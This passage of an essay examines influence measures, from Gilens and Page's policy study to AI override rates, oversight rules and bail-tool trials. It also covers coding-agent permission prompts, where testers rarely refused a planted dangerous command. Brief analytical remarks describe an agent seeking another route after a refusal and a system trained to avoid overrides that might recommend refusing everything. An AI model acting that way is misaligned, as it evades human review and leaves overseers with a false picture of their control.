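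| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

In Gilens and Page's study, average citizens' preferences seem to matter a good deal when considered alone, but their coefficient falls almost to zero once the model includes the preferences of affluent citizens and the positions of interest groups. Gilens and Page estimate that a proposal had about a 30 percent chance of adoption whether few or many average citizens wanted it. Its chance rose from about 18 percent to 45 percent as support among the affluent rose from one in five to four in five. They concluded that average citizens had little or no independent influence and often got their way by coincidence, which in Barry's terms is luck.

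The two income groups wanted nearly the same things, so only a small part of the data can show which of them the government is following. Across the 1,779 questions, the correlation between their levels of support was 0.94, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. Gilens and Page attributed some of this correlation to survey errors that affected both groups' figures, and their correction reduced it to 0.78.

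Bashir tested the method on simulated data in which he set each group's true influence. When he gave average citizens a coefficient of about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent, the method estimated it as essentially zero in over 20 percent of trials. The problem disappeared when he made the two groups' preferences less similar. He also pointed out that the original model explained only about 7 percent of the variation in policy outcomes, and that swapping the coefficients of average and affluent citizens hardly affected how many policy changes it predicted correctly.

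Gilens (2016) replied that the simulation was flawed and that there was no reason in principle to think the high correlation had biased the results. He is right about the principle, because correlation between two explanatory variables normally makes their separate effects less certain without pushing either estimate in a particular direction. But the analysis also corrects for shared survey error, and a wrong correction could favor one group. Regression also cannot rule out a factor that nobody measured, like the private advice in the president's case.

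### Who won the 185 disagreements

Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When do the Rich Win?*, used the same data to ask a simpler question. Majorities of the middle and the affluent, whom they call the rich, were on the same side of 1,594 proposals, or 89.6 percent. They disagreed on only 185:

| | Adopted | Not adopted | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich in favor, middle opposed | 40 | 67 | 37% |
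| Middle in favor, rich opposed | 20 | 58 | 26% |

The rich won when the government adopted a change they wanted or did not adopt one they opposed, so they won 40 + 58 = 98 times, or 53 percent. The middle won the other 87, or 47 percent. Coin tosses could easily produce a split this even. Bashir counted the same 185 cases and also found that the middle won 47 percent of them. This result is hard to reconcile with Gilens and Page's statement that when a majority of citizens disagrees with economic elites or organized interests, the citizens generally lose.

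It is easier to reconcile with their claim about influence. In *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, a reply to the political scientist Peter Enns, Gilens had already distinguished a group's influence from the match between its wishes and policy. A win rate measures the match, so it includes luck. The middle had a good deal of luck in these disagreements, because it opposed change in 107 of the 185 cases and the government did not adopt most proposals.

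The government adopted 60 of the 185 proposals, or about 32 percent. If neither group had any influence and every proposal had that same chance of adoption, the middle would have won about 98 times and the rich about 87. Instead, the rich won 98 times and the middle 87. The rich therefore had a modest advantage, even though the score was nearly even.

The adoption rates show the same advantage more directly. On the test that Dahl and his colleagues used on pairs of senators, the rich have the higher rate, 37 percent to 26 percent, though the gap is barely large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. Branham and colleagues also report these rates and conclude that the rich do slightly better but clearly do not dominate.

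Some of their other figures are less reassuring. When only the rich favored a proposal, the government adopted it 38.5 percent of the time, almost as often as when the poor, the middle and the rich all favored it (40 percent). When the poor and the middle favored a proposal that the rich opposed, the rate was 20.4 percent, slightly below the rate for proposals that none of the three groups favored. Some of these combinations contain only a few dozen cases, but the pattern is what one would expect if support from the rich mattered most.

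Branham and colleagues also found that Gilens and Page's result came mainly from proposals on which majorities of the rich and the middle class agreed. When both majorities favored a change, the government adopted it 44 percent of the time if the rich were more strongly in favor, and 35 percent if the middle class was. These cases can show whose wishes officials follow only if officials respond to the size of a majority, not just to which side has one. If they do, leaving out these cases, which make up nine-tenths of the data, discards most of the evidence.

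Gilens and Page answered their critics in a May 2016 article listed by the political science website Good Authority. They called some of the criticisms sensible but described five mistakes they thought the critics had made, and they stood by their central finding.

### When the same figures fit two explanations

Enns (2015), in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, argued that even where middle-income and affluent people disagree, policy ends up about where it would if officials followed the middle-income group and ignored the affluent. Gilens's reply about influence and coincidence also applies to this result, because a government that ignored the middle-income group could still give it much of what it wanted.

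Enns's *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research on Policy Responsiveness* (2026) challenges the evidence that policy ignores poorer groups. To find out whom officials follow, Gilens had concentrated on proposals for which two groups' support differed by more than ten percentage points. Enns argues that this choice, though it seems natural, produces Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern present in each part of the data disappears or reverses when the parts are combined.

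The effect is easiest to see with invented figures. Suppose each row below contains the same number of proposals:

| | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rich like it more | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| The rich like it more | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| The poor like it more | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| The poor like it more | 80% | 50% | 30% |

Adoption rises with support among the poor, from 30 to 40 percent for proposals that the rich like more and from 20 to 30 percent for proposals that the poor like more. But when all the proposals are combined, the adoption rate is 30 percent whether support among the poor is 20, 50 or 80 percent, so the poor seem to have no influence.

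One explanation is that officials respond to the poor, but something else, such as lobbying or the officials' own opinions, favors the proposals that the rich like more. Another is that officials follow only the rich. This also fits the table perfectly, because adoption rises steadily from 20 to 30 to 40 percent as support among the rich goes from 20 to 50 to 80 percent. More proposals with the same pattern would not help to choose between the two explanations.

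Enns found much the same problem in the real data. Gilens had 723 proposals on which the poor and the affluent differed by more than ten points, and his method gave a coefficient of 0.02 for the poor and 0.46 for the affluent. Enns then generated 1,000 artificial datasets in which both groups had equal influence, and the same method typically gave −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent. A researcher using it would have wrongly concluded that only the affluent had influence.

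The estimates from the real data changed to 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent once the analysis allowed for which group liked each proposal more. These similar estimates do not show that the groups have equal influence, because when Enns generated data in which officials followed only one group, the corrected methods still suggested that they responded to both. He also found that the kind of model Gilens and Page used in 2014, which includes all the groups together, is sensitive to the amount of shared survey error one assumes. He concluded that these data cannot establish which income group officials follow.

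Proposals that the affluent liked more than the poor did had a better chance of adoption, but Enns doubts that this necessarily benefited the affluent. In 1981, for example, 24 percent of the affluent and 12 percent of the poor supported supplying weapons to Communist China. Most of the affluent still opposed the idea, so a better chance of adoption would hardly have benefited them.

The statistician Andrew Gelman discussed the reanalysis with Enns in a blog post, *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires …"?* (2026). He had earlier found that political differences between states followed the opinions of richer voters more closely than those of poorer voters. Elected officials might therefore resemble their richer constituents without responding to them. Like the popularity of the president's bills, a state's politics could affect both sides of the comparison.

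Gelman nevertheless doubted that the political conclusion changed much, because he found it hard to believe that influence does not rise steeply toward the very top of the income scale. Enns agreed about the top, but the data contain almost nothing about people that rich. The 90th percentile was a family income of about $155,000 in 2022, which two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together. The study may have revealed little about billionaires, whichever side is right about the statistics.

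Enns thinks these data can at most be used to study the public as a whole. Using them this way, he found that policy changes were more likely when the public favored them and when interest groups did, with associations of similar size. The public's influence is a plausible explanation for the association with public opinion, but officials who already shared their voters' opinions could produce the same association without considering what voters wanted.

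## Override rates and what they leave undetermined

The research on federal policy had to estimate each group's preferences from surveys and then allow four years for the government to act. A decision log avoids both difficulties because it pairs each AI recommendation with the human decision that followed, often within minutes. The override rate, the share of recommendations that humans override, is easy to calculate from the log, but it does not show how many of the accepted recommendations changed a decision.

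### What a decision log contains

For each case, a good log records the recommendation and when it appeared, the human decision and when it was made, and the name of the person who made it. It may also record the person's reason for overriding the recommendation. The difference between the two times gives a rough estimate of how long the review took.

Review times are hard to interpret. A caseworker who accepts a recommendation after four seconds may have seen at once that the case was simple, or she may not have opened the file. One who takes ten minutes may have studied the evidence or been interrupted by a phone call. Caseworkers' reasons are more informative, but if an office asks for them only after an override, it learns most about the few cases in which the caseworker disagreed with the recommendation.

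*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a much fuller record of AI recommendations to clinicians. The record includes the patient's condition, the recommendation, whether the clinician accepted, modified or rejected it, the action she took, her identity, the payment contract she works under and the patient's later outcome, such as blood pressure after 30 days. It does not include what the clinician would have done without the recommendation.

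Their own model of acceptance needs that missing field. In simplified notation, the probability that a clinician accepts is

P(accept) = σ(β × [R(recommended action) − R(default action)]).

R is the value of an action for that patient under that contract. The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability, and β is larger for clinicians with more skill in the relevant area. The better the recommendation is compared with the default action, the more likely a clinician is to accept it. But the record contains only the recommended action and the one she took. When she accepts, these are the same, so a researcher has to get the default from another source.

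An office could find out what the reviewer would have decided on her own by asking for her view before showing her the recommendation. Laboratory researchers often do something similar. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people rely on AI advice when they should. Twenty used a multi-step procedure, in which a participant usually answers alone, sees the advice and then answers again. Raees and Papangelis point out that agreement with an AI system does not show how its advice influenced anyone. But asking for a first answer in every case would mean deciding every case twice, and the office probably bought the system to save time.

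### Rules on logging and review

The European Union's AI Act has logging rules for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, public benefits and policing. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, to help people identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

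For other systems, the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record, as the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes. Article 12 does not expressly require a field for the human decision, let alone one for the reviewer's earlier view. For this reason, *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough. It proposes also recording when authority passes between person and system, when someone exercises oversight and who owns the final decision. These additions would make it much easier to see who was responsible, but they do not include the reviewer's earlier view.

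The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output too readily. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and to keep the logs they control for at least six months. An office that keeps its logs for only six months can't compare this year's override rate with last year's.

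None of these three articles applies yet. According to the EU's amending regulation of July 2026, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to the listed high-risk uses and from August 2, 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Most systems already in use by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

Under *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the amended British provision for law enforcement, a decision is "based solely on automated processing" if there was no meaningful human involvement in it. That wording has been fully in force since February 5, 2026. *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the same test for the general data protection rules. The ICO updated its draft guidance on March 31, 2026. According to *New ICO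 guidance on ADM*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, the person involved must understand the system's logic and limitations and must act before the decision takes effect, so occasional spot checks are not enough.

Describing a tool as decision support does not show that a person makes the decision. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports the regulator's finding that many employers described their recruitment tools this way, but that there was often no meaningful human involvement in practice.

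In *Human review*, part of its audit advice, the ICO asks organizations to log each override and the reasons for it. Calculating an override rate also requires the number of decisions reviewed, which a log of overrides alone would not provide, but the ICO also asks for a record of reviewers' decisions and what they considered in making them. Its optional measures include "mystery shopping" exercises, which use deliberately misleading information to check that the reviewer's input is meaningful.

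The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, comes closest to asking for the missing field. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* suggests that organizations may ask operators for their own decision before showing them the system's, at least when time allows. It also advises auditors to consider whether the system's assessment should appear only on request or after the operator has recorded a judgment.

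The same document defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions. By that standard, a reviewer who overrides 20 percent of recommendations and is usually wrong does worse than one who overrides 2 percent and is usually right. An override rate doesn't show whether the overrides improved decisions, so an office that wants to meet the standard also needs evidence about results.

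### Reported rates and their denominators

Published override rates range from a few percent to nearly all recommendations, partly because they count different things:

| Setting | What counts as an override | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication alerts, range across the studies in a systematic review | prescriber goes ahead despite a warning | alerts | 46–96% |
| Spanish police risk assessments | officers depart from the system's recommendation | cases | 5% |
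| Coding agent, early 2026 | user refuses an action | permission prompts | 7% |
| Coding agent, August 2026 | user refuses an action | permission prompts | 3% |
| Coding agent, August 2026 | user rejects a plan | plans | 39% |

The medication figures come from a systematic review that Singh and colleagues cite. They are percentages of alerts, not of prescriptions, so a prescriber who dismisses nine alerts in ten may still write most of her prescriptions without seeing one. Most commentators have treated such high rates as a failure of the software, which interrupts clinicians so often that they stop paying attention.

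These logs also have the advantage of recording what the prescriber meant to do before she saw a warning, since an alert about a drug typically appears after she has entered an order. If she cancels 20 of 100 orders after a warning, the alerts are a plausible cause of all 20 cancellations. She might have noticed some of the mistakes herself, and the log omits drugs she never ordered because she expected an alert (a case of anticipated reactions). Still, an override rate of 80 percent here leaves less undetermined about influence than a rate of 5 percent does when the recommendation comes before the person's decision.

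Officials usually see a risk score before they decide. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers then decided whether to charge a suspect or offer a rehabilitation program. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), they frequently followed the tool's recommendation. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95 percent of cases. The EDPS comments that such close agreement may reflect trust in the tool but raises doubts about how independent the officers' judgment is.

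Override rates can also be low for reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to place each unemployed person in one of three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but according to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to change it. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above, the EDPS reports.

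In an office with such a manager, an override rate near zero mostly measures the manager's power over the advisers. The advisers might have disagreed with many of the categories and followed them anyway. The EDPS reports a similar problem with Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but performance targets rewarded them for the number they issued, and many passed notices on without proper review.

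The most recent figures concern coding agents, AI systems that write software and run commands on a user's computer. In its manual mode, Anthropic's Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from earlier in 2026, reports that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August users approved 97 percent of prompts but rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented. People may find it easier to have an opinion about a plan than about one command among dozens, and rejecting a plan may often mean asking for a revision.

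The set of prompts changed over time, so the fall in refusals does not by itself show that users became less careful or that the agent improved. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts bypassed. If a user refuses 30 of 1,000 prompts and then writes a rule that lets through 500 routine commands she used to approve, her refusal rate doubles from 3 to 6 percent, although she still stops the same 30 commands.

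Users can also exercise control outside the prompts. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarizes an Anthropic study from February 2026. New users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for experienced users. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. The rate at which users refuse prompts would not measure this shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

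Anthropic also tested how well people review prompts. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of the commands shown early in a session but about 5 percent of those shown after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, including 800 that testers approved, and missed six that testers caught. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less about the damage, but the decline within sessions suggests that repetition matters too.

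Anthropic published these results to explain a product change. From August 14, 2026, the automated check replaced most permission prompts by default for new sessions on several individual and team plans. The 97 percent figure therefore applies to a kind of review that has since become less common.

### One log, three histories

Suppose an AI system recommends approving or refusing each of 1,000 applications, and a reviewer makes the final decision. The log contains 950 acceptances and 50 overrides, the same 5 percent override rate as in the Spanish audit. Very different sequences of events could have produced this log.

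In one scenario, the reviewer would have reached the recommended decision on her own in all 950 cases where she accepted the recommendation, and the opposite decision in the 50 where she overrode it. The recommendations may have helped her work faster, but they didn't change the decision any applicant got.

In another scenario, the reviewer would have agreed with the system in only 700 cases on her own. She disagreed in the other 300, overriding the system in 50 and deferring to it in 250. Those 250 applicants got a different decision because of the AI system, but the log lists their cases as "accepted," just like the 700 where she agreed.

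Singh and colleagues describe such a clinician, who accepts 95 percent of recommendations because she accepts most things put in front of her. They consider her acceptances nearly uninformative. Their basic formula represents her somewhat poorly, because it treats low skill as a small β, and a β close to zero gives an acceptance probability near one half, which fits someone who accepts at random rather than someone who accepts almost everything.

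In the last history, influence runs mostly from the reviewer to the system. An earlier version of the system would have recommended the opposite of what she wanted in 250 of these 1,000 cases. Its developers then trained it on her past overrides, and it now recommends what she wants in 200 of those 250 cases. She overrides the other 50. As in the first history, the recommendations change none of her decisions, but her past overrides have changed 200 of the recommendations. The system resembles Dahl's chameleon because it predicts her decision and recommends it.

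| | Reviewer alone would have agreed | Accepted decisions the AI changed | Outcomes the reviewer changed, including through training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer already agrees | 950 | 0 | 50 |
| The reviewer often defers | 700 | 250 | 50 |
| The system has learned from her | 950 | 0 | 250 |

Each application could have the same recommendation, decision and time stamps in all three histories, so no analysis of the log could tell the histories apart.

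The full range is even wider. For each of the 950 accepted applications, the log is consistent with the reviewer alone making either the same decision or the opposite one, so the AI system could have changed anywhere from 0 to 950 decisions.

Dahl's measure of power, M, is the difference between two probabilities, p1 − p2. Here p1 is the probability that the reviewer's decision matches the recommendation when she sees it, and p2 is the probability that she would have made the same decision without seeing it. In the log, her decision matched the recommendation in 950 of 1,000 cases, so p1 is 0.95, but the log doesn't include p2. If p2 is 0.95, M is 0, and if p2 is 0.70, M is 0.25. With no information about p2, M could be as high as 0.95.

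M could even be slightly negative. The reviewer may dislike the system so much that its advice to approve makes her refuse an application she would otherwise have approved. If this explains all 50 overrides, and she would have agreed with every other recommendation anyway, p2 is 1 and M is −0.05. An override therefore proves that she did not follow the advice, but the advice may still have affected her.

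The upper extreme is implausible in most offices, because it would mean that the reviewer, left alone, would have decided every application against the recommendation. A little outside information can rule out much of the range. Suppose that she approved 90 percent of applications before she had the system, and that the system also recommends approving 90 percent. If the new applications resemble the old ones, she, deciding alone, and the system would each refuse 100 of the 1,000. They would disagree on at most 200 applications, and only if they refused entirely different people. The system therefore cannot have changed more than 200 of the accepted decisions.

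The range would narrow further if we knew how often she agrees with the system when she cannot see its advice. Suppose a trial that hides the recommendations shows that she would match 700 of the 1,000. Up to 50 of these may be applications where she overrode the system, if seeing the advice led her to decide against it. She would therefore have decided between 650 and 700 of the 950 accepted applications the same way without the advice, and the system changed her decision on the other 250 to 300. The trial reduces the width of the range from 950 to 50, which another 100,000 log entries of the same kind could not have done.

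### Systems that learn from overrides

Singh and colleagues propose a system that learns from its reviewers by treating each override as a lesson, much as developers train chatbots on people's choices between two answers. They hope that overrides will become rarer because the recommendations will come to reflect the clinicians' judgment. If this works, the override rate will fall as the clinicians' influence on the system grows. An auditor who read the falling rate as growing deference to the system would be mistaking the clinicians' influence for its opposite.

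A system that learns from overrides can also stop giving good advice. In one of their examples, 35 of 50 primary care doctors override a recommendation to start an effective heart failure drug because they have never prescribed it and do not trust themselves to. A simple learning system would treat these overrides as evidence that the recommendation was poor and stop making it. The 70 percent override rate would disappear, but patients would be worse off.

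Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias. They propose estimating each clinician's skill separately, so that the system can tell a lack of confidence from a medical objection. They distinguish overrides caused by private information about the patient, a difference of opinion, lack of time, a local protocol or lack of skill. Clinicians don't label their overrides by cause, so the system has to infer the cause from patterns. The proposal grew out of work in a live deployment, but its specific predictions are still being tested.

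A system trained to recommend what a reviewer will accept may not learn what she would have chosen herself. She might approve 60 percent of a group of borderline applications on her own, but accept almost any recommendation about them because she finds them hard. If developers reward the system only for avoiding overrides, its training doesn't push it to match her own choices in that group. It could recommend refusing every application, and the log would contain no overrides. Learning from overrides can therefore make a system match its reviewer's judgment where she has firm views but shape her decisions where she doesn't.

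### What 5 percent does measure

The override rate is a fairly good measure of how the reviewer affects the outcome, rather than how the system affects the reviewer. In Dahl's terms, the reviewer is now A, and the final outcomes are the response.

Suppose the office would carry out every recommendation if the reviewer were not there. The log then contains the "otherwise" that Dahl's definition needs, because each recommendation is the outcome without her. With her, 950 of the 1,000 outcomes match the recommendations, so she makes a difference in 50 cases, or 5 percent.

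Removing the reviewer would change 50 outcomes whether she already agreed with the system or often deferred to it. Removing the system's recommendations would change none of her decisions if she already agreed, but 250 if she often deferred. An office could therefore have a reviewer with little effect on outcomes and a system with little effect on the reviewer, because the two usually agree.

The calculation assumes that the system would make the same recommendations without her. If the system has learned from her overrides, the current log still gives 5 percent, which correctly measures the effect of removing her this week. But it understates her whole effect, because without her earlier overrides the system would have recommended something else in another 200 cases. Including those cases, her effect on outcomes since the training began is 25 percent.

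How much a reviewer changes outcomes also depends on what would happen without review. When a coding agent asks for permission, the action does not run until the user approves it. Users who refuse 3 percent of prompts change the outcome of 3 percent of the proposed actions if the alternative is a mode in which every action runs. If the alternative is a user who never answers, they change the outcome of the other 97 percent by approving them. Both figures are correct, so a report of the override rate should state which alternative it uses.

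Changing a recommendation also does not always change the outcome. A coding agent that meets a refusal may look for another way to finish the task. Some recommendations that Home Office staff accept may never take effect, because accepting a recommendation does not carry it out. An applicant's appeal may restore the original recommendation. To measure the reviewer's effect on people's lives, a researcher has to follow the cases beyond the log.

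Counting cases also gives every override the same weight. The reviewer may be the most valuable person in the office if each of the 50 overrides stopped a wrongful refusal of housing benefit, but the office could probably do without the reviewer if the overrides only corrected minor details.

The overall refusal rate can reveal little about rare but serious errors. Suppose, in an example based on the coding study, that ten of 10,000 proposed commands are dangerous and users refuse 3 percent of all prompts, or 300. If they catch dangerous commands as often as the testers did, they stop only one or two of the ten. If they caught all ten and changed nothing else, they would refuse about 309 prompts, and the rate would rise from 3 percent to 3.1 percent. Hardly anyone watching the rate would notice that improvement, or a similar decline.

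### Why offices should still monitor the rate

The override rate needs careful interpretation because of these limits, but it is easy to collect and available every day. If it jumps from 5 to 15 percent in the week after a software update, the update has probably gone wrong, and someone should look at the cases. That warning is useful even though the reviewers may have been deferring in hundreds of other cases.

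An office can learn more by comparing reviewers, provided that it assigns cases at random. Suppose one reviewer overrides 1 percent of recommendations and another overrides 12 percent. Their cases are alike on average, so for at least 11 percent of applicants the decision must depend on who reviews the case. The comparison estimates a counterfactual, because one reviewer's cases indicate how she would have decided the other's. It does not show which reviewer judges better or which is closer to the decisions she would make alone. If the office instead gives harder cases to its more experienced staff, the comparison could easily mislead.

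Planted errors help to separate agreement from deference. The EDPS describes a version of this in airport security, where software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable times and shows screeners whether they caught them. An office could occasionally insert a clearly wrong recommendation and correct it before it took effect. If two reviewers both override 5 percent of ordinary recommendations, but the first catches 18 of 20 planted errors and the second catches 3, the second reviewer's acceptances would deserve much less confidence. Even the first reviewer might defer on difficult cases, because plausible errors are harder to resist than obvious ones.

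Overrides are also some evidence that reviewers can use their authority. An office that claims meaningful human involvement but has no overrides in 10,000 cases should be able to explain why. The system may be very accurate on simple cases, but it is also possible that a manager has forbidden overrides, as some did in Poland, or that the override button is so hard to find that nobody uses it. Interviewing reviewers and watching them work for a few hours would probably reveal the reason sooner than collecting more statistics.

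The rate becomes much less useful if an office turns it into a target. If a reviewer must override at least 5 percent of recommendations, she can meet her quota by reversing harmless ones. If she must stay below 5 percent, she can stop objecting once she reaches the limit. The logged rate will be close to 5 percent whatever she thinks of the recommendations. The Home Office's stated policy is to have no such targets, which at least keeps this distortion out of its counts.

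## Experiments that hide the AI recommendation

No one could tell from the 1,000-case log whether the AI system had changed 250 of the reviewer's decisions or none, because she saw a recommendation in every case. An office can observe how she decides without recommendations by running the system on new applications, storing every recommendation, and showing her a randomly chosen half. The system is in silent deployment for the other half, meaning that it produces recommendations she doesn't see.

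A hidden recommendation cannot influence a decision-maker, just as the commands of Dahl's man on the street corner cannot influence drivers, but she will often do what the system recommends anyway. In Dahl's measure, M, p1 is how often she agrees with the recommendations she sees, and p2 is how often she agrees with the ones hidden from her.

Suppose the office tries this with 2,000 applications, and she agrees with 950 of the 1,000 recommendations she sees. If she would usually reach the same decisions on her own, she also agrees with about 950 of the 1,000 hidden ones, and M is about 0. If she often defers to the system, she agrees with only about 700 of the hidden ones, and M is about 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25.

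The cases where the recommendation is hidden have to be chosen at random to avoid confounding, because a reviewer who could decide when to look at the advice would probably look when a case was hard. With 1,000 cases in each half, chance would rarely shift a measured value of 0.25 by more than about 0.03.

The experiment would still give M = 0 for a reviewer whose past overrides had trained the system to recommend what she wants. To detect her influence on the system, the office could run an old version on the same applications, without showing its output to reviewers, and count how many recommendations differ.

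### Bail hearings in Dane County

Courts in Dane County, Wisconsin, ran an experiment of this kind from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the first real-world randomized trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions. Soon after an arrest, a judge held a short hearing and chose between a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, and cash bail, which the defendant had to deposit before release.

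The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, is far simpler than most current AI. It turns nine facts, mostly about the defendant's criminal record, into scores for the risk of missing a court date, committing a new crime or committing a violent one. A local formula then converts the scores into a recommendation. Court employees calculated the scores for every case, but gave the judge the printed results only if the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, and prosecutors could not see the next number, so they could not choose which group a case went into.

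Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyzed 1,891 first arrests from the early part of the trial. Their counts supply both of Dahl's probabilities:

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends signature bond, judge agrees | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
| Tool recommends cash bail, judge agrees | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
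| Judge agrees, all cases | 659 of 943 (69.9%) | 716 of 948 (75.5%) |
| Judge sets signature bond, all cases | 705 of 943 (74.8%) | 705 of 948 (74.4%) |

M is 0.755 − 0.699, or about 5.6 percentage points. The standard error is 2.0 points, so the data are compatible with an effect of about 2 to 10 points. Based on the hidden cases, the judge would probably have agreed with roughly 660 of the 948 visible recommendations without seeing them.

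The printout made the judge more likely to set a signature bond when the tool recommended one and more likely to require cash bail when it recommended cash. These two shifts almost exactly cancelled, so the overall rate of cash bail hardly changed, as the last row of the table shows. Imai and colleagues were measuring that overall rate when they found that the tool had little overall effect on the judge's decisions, so their finding is consistent with the shifts described here. In Dahl's terms, M is about 0.06 if the response is "decides as the tool recommends" and about 0.004 if the response is "requires cash bail." Both figures are correct, so the response should be specified before anyone's power over it is measured.

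The average may also combine different effects on different defendants. In the same 1,891 cases, women received signature bonds 79 percent of the time without the printout and 84 percent with it, while the share for men fell from 74 to 72 percent. Imai and colleagues treat this pattern as only suggestive. The groups are small enough for chance to explain both changes.

Even in the agreement rate, influences in opposite directions can cancel out. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, call a decision "yielding" if the person would agree with the recommendation only when it is shown, and "contrarian" if the person would agree only when it is hidden. M is the share of yielding decisions minus the share of contrarian ones. In Dane County, 5.6 percent of decisions could have been yielding and none contrarian. But the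 same figures would result if about 30 percent were yielding and 24 percent contrarian, in which case the tool would have changed more than half of all decisions. It is hard to believe any judge would react that way, but ruling it out requires an assumption about how people respond to advice, because nobody can observe the same decision with the recommendation both shown and hidden.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the trial's final report, which used data from all 30 months, and describes modest but statistically significant shifts toward the recommendations. The shift was larger for some defendants. Among those who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 58 percent received a signature bond without the printout and 45 percent with it.

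The printout did not measurably change what defendants did. New criminal activity occurred in 28 percent of cases with the printout and 27 percent of those without it, and the researchers found no significant difference in missed court dates or days in jail. Their best guess is that the scores did not separate risky defendants from safe ones very well, and that the bail decision changed the behavior of only about 5 percent of defendants. A recommendation can therefore have measurable power over an official but almost no effect on the problem the official is trying to solve.

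### Utah's judges, who overrode the same tool twice as often

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 9,855 first arrests from a later trial of the same assessment in four Utah counties. The judges decided from written files, without a hearing, and each defendant stayed in the same group for any later arrest. The tool recommended release without cash bail in about two-thirds of cases, but the judges were much harsher. They agreed with about 42 percent of the recommendations when they could not see them and about 48 percent when they could.

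| | Agreement, hidden | Agreement, shown | Override rate when shown | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County | 70% | 76% | 24% | 0.06 |
| Utah | 42% | 48% | 52% | 0.06 |

By Dahl's measure, the tool had about the same influence in both places. Utah's judges overrode it more often because they disagreed with it more often to begin with, so their higher override rate doesn't show that they were more independent of it.

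The consequences for defendants did differ, because in most of the Utah disagreements the tool recommended release and the judge required cash bail. The shifts therefore could not cancel out as they had in Dane County, and the share of defendants whom judges released without cash bail rose from about 18 to 24 percent.

### Kentucky in 2011: a recommendation added to a prediction

Researchers have also had to use events that nobody designed as experiments, such as a change in Kentucky's bail law. Court officers there had long calculated a risk level for people under arrest and could mention it to the judge in a short phone call about bail. In June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges require no money from defendants at low or moderate risk. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how risk levels were calculated.

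*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013 to estimate the added effect of the recommendation. Before the law, judges set bail without money for about 31 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants. Afterwards, that rate rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the rate for high-risk defendants, who serve as a comparison group because the law included no recommendation for them.

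A second comparison uses defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk. The risk score ran from 0 to 24, with 13 counted as moderate and 14 as high. After the law, defendants just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. Some of this gap had other causes, because "moderate" sounds better than "high" and fewer of the defendants below the line had earlier felony convictions. But both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Albright attributes the remaining 6.2 points to the recommendation, an increase of about 40 percent over the 16 percent of defendants just above the line who avoided money bail.

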